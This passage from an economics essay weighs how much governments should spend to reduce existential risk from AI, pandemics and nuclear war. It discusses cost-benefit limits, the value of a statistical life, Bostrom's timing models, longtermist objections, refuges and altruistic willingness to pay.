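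Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised the problem in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides on Jones's paper. He put a double question mark beside the effectiveness figure of 0.01. With that figure, the simple formula implies spending about $1,000 per person, while the full model's baseline implies about 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Lashkari also doubted the survey behind the risk estimates, because people tend to shift very small probabilities towards the middle of the scale and their answers depend on how a question is framed. He quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk.

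Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but she doubts that the VSL reflects what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She compares AI risk with asteroid risk. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion on planetary defence and halved the yearly risk of an impact that would devastate the country, from 2.4 to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 expected American lives, at about $0.75 million each. The comparable value in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

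Chevalier takes this as a sign that the government spends too little on asteroid defence by the usual standard, perhaps because the public cannot easily judge small probabilities or because other countries can free-ride. But the cost per life may be low simply because the asteroid mission was a bargain. Her figure does not show that Congress would have refused to pay more, and 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA. Still, the figure suggests that passing a cost-benefit test is not enough to get a programme funded.

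### Catastrophes that do not kill

Like Ord's estimate of AI risk, others include outcomes in which most people live. In the survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median estimate for extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment" combined was 5%. Growiec and Prettner also count permanent disempowerment as doom. Lashkari adds mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power.

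An analyst who uses such an estimate in a VSL calculation counts deaths that would not happen. If only one in ten of the catastrophes that the $10 billion might prevent would kill billions of people, the programme would need about a 1 in 6,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe of some kind to justify its cost. That is still a low bar if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, because the programme would need to remove less than 0.1% of that risk, but if the risk is 1%, it would need to remove 1.5%.

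The estimate also needs a partial correction in the other direction, because an AI disaster that killed everyone, rather than five-ninths of Americans, would be 1.8 times as bad as the catastrophe Shulman and Thornley price. People would presumably also pay something to avoid living under a hostile or indifferent AI. Wage studies cannot measure that preference, so a cost-benefit analysis restricted to deaths counts it as zero.

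### Several catastrophes at once

Jones asks whether spending on a risk is worthwhile with everything else held fixed, as do Shulman and Thornley. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in "Averting Catastrophes" (2015) that this approach can give the wrong answer when a society faces several large threats. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people poorer, which makes each further dollar they give up a greater loss to them. So two projects may each pass a cost-benefit test on their own but not be worth doing together.

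The effect is negligible for small projects. Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs about 0.13% of GDP a year, too little to change what a dollar is worth to the people paying for it. But the effect matters for spending on Jones's scale. If AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war each justified spending 15.8% of GDP, a government that added up the three results would spend nearly half the country's income. Anyone arguing for AI spending of several per cent of GDP therefore needs to say what the country would do about the other risks.

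### The cost of slowing AI down

Jones treats the arrival of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on safety. A law that delayed AI would also delay its benefits. Many of those benefits would go to people alive today, so an argument based only on the interests of present people has to account for that delay.

In an earlier paper, "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), which he summarises in slides from August 2025, Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. How much risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should accept up to a 33% chance of extinction. With the stronger risk aversion that many economists think realistic, the limit falls to 2% or less, because people who are already well off would be risking their lives for goods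 that add little to their wellbeing. But if AI also halved death rates, even the most cautious person in his model would accept a risk of about 25%, because AI would reduce their risk of dying from other causes, such as cancer, and the cause of death matters little to them.

Growiec and Prettner leave out the gain in life expectancy and reach a more cautious result. On their preferred assumptions about risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay large sums to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop AI if the risk cannot be eliminated. If the value of extra consumption has no upper limit, the planner may prefer to develop AI despite the risk, but would still pay a good deal for safety.

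An analyst can value the medical benefits in the same way as the catastrophe. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, a one-year delay would lead to about 1.5 million more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.8pp. A cut of that size would remove most of a 1% risk but only 4% of a 20% risk. Most people who die each year are old, so the threshold would be lower if the analyst counted years of life instead of lives. It would also be lower if the cures took decades to arrive, as they might, judging by drug trials.

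The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

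The 97% figure is not a recommendation. The same calculation would favour killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, which very few of the people concerned would choose. Bostrom's later models allow for discounting, the declining value of extra years and safety work that makes AI less dangerous over time. In these models, a delay is often worthwhile but usually lasts months or a few years. He thinks the best time to delay is just after developers build a system capable of general intelligence and before they deploy it widely, because safety researchers will learn most from studying the real system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

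In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom is more guarded than that suggests, and says in the version he posted online that other important factors would have to be weighed before deciding which timeline is best overall. His results also depend heavily on AI being the only route to much longer lives. He accepts that if effective treatments for ageing came from elsewhere, or from narrower AI, it could make sense to wait much longer. Interests also differ among people now alive, since the old and the sick lose most from a delay and the young have more time to wait.

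None of these models is a reason to oppose safety research done alongside development. In Bostrom's model, research that makes AI safer sooner is worthwhile at almost any level of risk. But safety policy is hard to separate from the pace of AI. Lashkari notes that most of the mitigation measures experts have proposed would affect AI development, and Shulman and Thornley say that avoiding disaster probably requires cautious deployment as well as research. Their $10 billion does not include the benefits the country would lose if government policy delayed AI.

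## Why the authors want longtermists to accept a cost-benefit limit

Someone who cares mainly about future generations would accept much higher spending, and a much longer delay to AI, than a calculation about present people would justify. Shulman and Thornley still want longtermists to keep to a cost-benefit limit in politics, because they think that voters would not tolerate much more and that spending much more would add little safety.

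### The overshoot argument

The longtermist argument from the size of the future assumes that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives would be good on average, and that a future with more good lives in it is better. If so, extinction would be an overwhelming loss because those people would never exist, and even slightly reducing its probability is worth almost any sacrifice by people alive now. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots", because it justifies extreme sacrifices as well as higher spending.

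A rough extension of Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation adds future lives. Suppose a catastrophe would prevent 1,000 future lives for every person it killed, and an analyst valued and discounted those lives exactly like present ones. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth about $650 trillion, or 21 years of US GDP. A $1 trillion programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 1.5 in a million. Many longtermists expect far more than 1,000 future lives for each present one.

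Shulman and Thornley call a policy built on this premise a "strong longtermist policy", and they describe what it might involve. A government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that add even slightly to existential risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies underground or in remote places, where residents would be permanently cut off from the rest of the world and train to rebuild civilisation. It could pay other countries large fees to let it monitor their water for new pathogens. To fund all this, it would have to raise taxes, particularly on consumption, and cut programmes that do little about existential risk, such as Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of new medicines.

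Some of the measures would not be ruinously expensive. One commenter on the Forum thought that $1 billion could buy a useful amount of refuge, and that while storing five years of food for the whole country might cost $1 trillion, preparing to scale up emergency foods would cost only hundreds of millions. Thornley replied that the extreme burden would come from the policy as a whole, which would probably call for many large refuges.

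A government that tried all this would lose the support of most of its citizens. Shulman and Thornley therefore call the policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. They expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to do better, because it seldom makes citizens pay much more than the benefit is worth to them and because agencies already use the method. They admit that it would still need people to campaign for it. Most people find a global catastrophe hard to imagine, and anyone who campaigns to prevent one bears a large part of the burden for a tiny share of the benefit. Longtermists are willing to bear that burden for other people's sake.

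### Whether longtermism has to overshoot

In his comments on the 2023 post, Ord denied that longtermists are committed to such sacrifices. Someone can believe that people matter equally no matter when they live and still think there are limits to what a government may force some people to endure for the benefit of others. Similarly, few people who think birthplace is morally irrelevant conclude that their government should demand vast sacrifices to help foreigners. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of gross world product, with 1% as a possible longer-term target.

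Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of strong longtermism, see less room for such limits. In an abstract quoted in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, they describe strong longtermism as a claim about value, but suggest that a matching claim about what people ought to do plausibly follows "even by non-consequentialist lights". But even if people have a duty to make sacrifices for the future, a government need not have the right to force them to do so.

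Thornley replied to Ord that the objection about demanding extreme sacrifice applies only to the argument from the size of the future. Other longtermist arguments may not demand such sacrifice, but they don't set a limit on government spending. An official needs to know the smallest reduction in risk that would justify each $1 billion of cost. Cost-benefit analysis provides this figure, which is about 1.5 in a million on the cautious inputs.

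This is a good reply to anyone who wants a rule for choosing between measures. It is less persuasive as a reason why governments *cannot* use other longtermist arguments, since legislatures set defence budgets every year without such a threshold. Thornley called Ord's 1% a good target, but for the United States that would be about $310 billion a year, nearly eight times the annual cost of the package. Whether that much spending would pass a cost-benefit test depends on how high the risk is and how much the spending would reduce it.

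Ord also thought the comparison attacked a straw man. It seemed to offer a choice between ignoring future generations and maximising total wellbeing with no regard for political feasibility, and he asked whether anyone seriously advocates the second option. Thornley said that he and Shulman were not arguing against anyone in particular. They hoped to reach policymakers, who might know only the argument from the size of the future and assume that longtermists want to impose whatever it implies. That explains why they discuss the extreme policy. But as Ord said, its faults don't show that governments should stop at the cost-benefit limit, because there are many options between the two.

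### Persuading voters and overruling them

In the Forum version, Shulman and Thornley wrote that there are clear moral objections to "pursuing" democratically unacceptable policies. The philosopher Richard Chappell found this too conservative. He wrote that the current electorate would not accept closing factory farms, but that it would be ridiculous to object morally to people who campaign for it. A government would adopt the policy only if they succeeded, and by then the electorate would accept it.

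Thornley agreed, and explained that the objection was to governments instituting such policies, not to citizens arguing for them. In the book, Shulman and Thornley now write of "governments implementing" them. Chappell also noticed that if "democratically unacceptable" means that a policy could not survive in a democracy, the natural complaint is that it won't work, rather than that it is wrong. The new wording doesn't fix this problem.

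Ord made the same point. He argued that voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and that people admire leaders who move ahead of public opinion, as some did in ending slavery. His example was a safety measure that costs the US government $10 million and saves a tenth of a statistical life. That is $100 million per life, more than eight times the central VSL, so the measure fails a cost-benefit test. Ord considered such a measure inefficient but not undemocratic.

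Thornley accepted the example. He said a policy is democratically unacceptable only if its cost exceeds what citizens are willing to pay by both a large factor and a large amount. This is a significant concession, because a modest refuge programme could fail a cost-benefit test and still be acceptable by this standard. The appeal to democracy therefore rules out ruinous policies but does not support a limit exactly where costs equal benefits.

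Ord also thought that cost-benefit arguments may sway civil servants who have to apply official tests, but have little effect on politicians and voters, many of whom find the method boring or repellent. He believed concern for future generations could be more popular. Thornley replied that he and Shulman were proposing a criterion for what governments should fund, and that campaigners could use longtermist reasons to get measures that met it funded. Ord then concluded that they were "not too far apart".

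### How much safety the limit gives up

Shulman and Thornley claim that longtermists would give up very little by accepting the limit, since a policy driven by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk nearly as much as a strong longtermist one. Longtermists give high priority to AI safety research and pandemic prevention, which on the chapter's figures are also cheap ways to save people alive today. The two policies differ most clearly over nuclear war, which is much more likely to kill billions of people than to end humanity's prospects. A strong longtermist government would move some of the money for preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics. It would also keep paying for measures too expensive to pass a cost-benefit test.

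Shulman and Thornley expect the extra spending to achieve little, partly because each measure reduces the benefit of the others. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if one does. Paying biomedical researchers to do safer work would halve the first probability, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory would halve the second.

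| Measures in place | Chance of more than 1,000 infections | Chance of existential catastrophe if so | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Safer research | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Observatory | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Both | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

Safer research cuts the risk by 0.5pp on its own, but by only 0.25pp once the observatory exists.

Shulman and Thornley make clear that the numbers are invented, and the size of the effect depends on how much risk the earlier measures remove. The observatory in the example removes half, while their actual package would remove between 5% and 27% of the risk that Ord's estimates imply. If later measures worked as they do in the example, they would therefore keep 73% to 95% of their effect. A government that funded everything that passes the test might remove more risk than the package does, but nobody has estimated how much. Some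 measures also make others more effective. For example, early warning of a new pathogen is more useful to a country that has prototype vaccines ready.

Their other reason for expecting diminishing returns is more convincing. They think the most promising measures pass the cost-benefit test, which leaves only weaker ones for a strong longtermist policy to add. This is plausible while spending is so low. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it ill-suited to the most extreme threats, and they estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on preventing an AI catastrophe. But their expectation of "steeply diminishing returns" rests on argument, because nobody has measured how spending affects existential risk.

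If Ord is right that a cost-benefit test would approve a much smaller package, the limit excludes more of the useful measures and the gap between the two policies grows. International cooperation would narrow that gap. Shulman and Thornley give the example of replacing fossil fuels, which may cost any one country more than it gains but be worthwhile for a coalition. Replacing them would also lower existential risk indirectly, since extreme climate change could worsen conflicts and leave humanity less able to recover from other disasters.

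### Refuges and altruistic willingness to pay

Shulman and Thornley call measures "pure longtermist goods" if they would greatly benefit the distant future but do very little for present people. Their main example is a refuge, a large, well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save at most a small fraction of the people alive today, so it would have almost no value in an ordinary cost-benefit test.

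Shulman and Thornley's solution is to count citizens' altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP), the amount people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue in "Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis" (2017) that people are worse off when a government compromises something they care about morally, such as wilderness, animals or future generations. Posner and Sunstein say that the best measure of this loss is what people would pay to avoid it, and that regulators should include that amount in cost-benefit analyses.

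There are American precedents. In a 2010 rule on disabled access, the Department of Justice noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each to make buildings accessible. Two years later, to support a rule on prisons, it estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), an appeals court struck down a way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people get from knowing that pristine wilderness exists. Posner and Sunstein suggest that a court could treat an analysis that excludes moral commitments as "arbitrary and capricious", which is grounds for invalidating a rule. All of this concerns what agencies do, so it wouldn't oblige Congress to pay for a refuge.

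The EPA has objected to counting altruism because people who care about others care about what those others pay as well as what they receive, so the two effects cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for the refuges we build. That is true if today's taxpayers pay, but a government that borrows the money passes some of the cost on to future generations. Shulman and Thornley respond to the suggestion that charities should build refuges instead by arguing that many people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too, which a government can guarantee.

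If 330 million Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. The $5 is hypothetical. As evidence that public concern about extinction could grow, they cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Respondents didn't have to pay anything, and they might have shown much less enthusiasm if they had.

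Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that future people cannot defend their own interests through politics or markets. Under Shulman and Thornley's proposal, any protection future people receive beyond what also helps present people would depend entirely on present people's generosity. Longtermists may increase that generosity by making their case in public, which would raise the limit on spending.

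### Why longtermists should commit to the limit

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit sincerely to the cost-benefit limit. They reject the tactics of lobbying privately for more than longtermists ask for in public and of raising the public demand once the cheap measures are funded. They think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and they also expect a sincere commitment to get better results.

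Shulman and Thornley compare longtermists' position to that of Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival. Once he is in town, he has nothing to gain by paying, so a purely self-interested man who can't hide his intentions will be left behind. He does better if he is the kind of person who keeps his promise. Longtermists want influence over catastrophe policy, but other citizens may fear that longtermists would use government to impose burdens for the sake of the distant future. If that fear keeps longtermists out of politics, both present and future people lose. They add that a compromise would save the money opposing groups spend cancelling out each other's lobbying.

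The promise is hard to make believable. The driver can find out whether the hitchhiker paid, but outsiders can't easily observe private lobbying, and no one can bind a group as loose as longtermists. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists speak up for the compromise now, build a reputation for cooperation, and support executive orders and laws that make the criterion part of government decisions. Laws would be more durable than executive orders, as shown by the revocation of the 2023 Circular A-4 after little more than a year.

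This argument justifies a precise limit better than the appeal to democracy does. People could argue endlessly about what counts as "nothing too burdensome," but outsiders can check a cost-benefit ratio, at least if they accept the risk estimates behind it.

### What individuals and officials should do

The limit applies to what longtermists ask of governments. One Forum commenter thought the effective altruism movement had often failed to separate this from the question of which causes an impartial individual should work on. As a result, critics read advice to donors as a plan for the state. The same commenter noted that, if only present people count, Shulman and Thornley haven't shown that an extra dollar spent on preventing catastrophes does more good than a dollar given to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives.

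The chapter's figures support this. A 0.1pp cut in the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million expected lives worldwide, so a $400 billion package costs $80,000 per life saved, or $16,000 if the cut is 0.5pp. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, the $10 billion for AI would have to cut the risk by 0.04pp, a far larger cut than it needs to pass the government's test.

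The commenter who had worked on risk policy in Britain expected officials to respond well when someone points out inconsistencies in how they assess risks. He expected more resistance to large spending commitments, or to any mechanism that would hold ministers to them. He had come to favour campaigns on known dangers, such as hazardous biological research, over general efforts to raise spending on risk. This is a reason for longtermists to put specific measures ahead of the general criterion.

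Matt Boyd, who studies catastrophic risk in New Zealand, agreed that the case for prevention doesn't need longtermism. He suggested that the public could influence national risk assessments, in which governments rank the threats they face. Boyd and Wilson found in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* that these assessments omit almost all the largest risks and give little justification for basic assumptions such as the time horizon and discount rate. Boyd proposed letting citizens vary the assumptions and see how the rankings change. This might also show how much they would pay for the sake of future people.

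Boyd disagreed with Shulman and Thornley on one point about refuges, arguing that on an island, preparations that keep a remnant of humanity alive can also protect the whole present population. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, and Boyd has argued that the ability to make biofuel for farm machinery could prevent famine there after a nuclear war. A measure like that might pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. He also applied the democratic argument to inaction, writing that a government that knowingly neglects a catastrophic risk is making an undemocratic decision unless it has evidence that the electorate would authorise the neglect.
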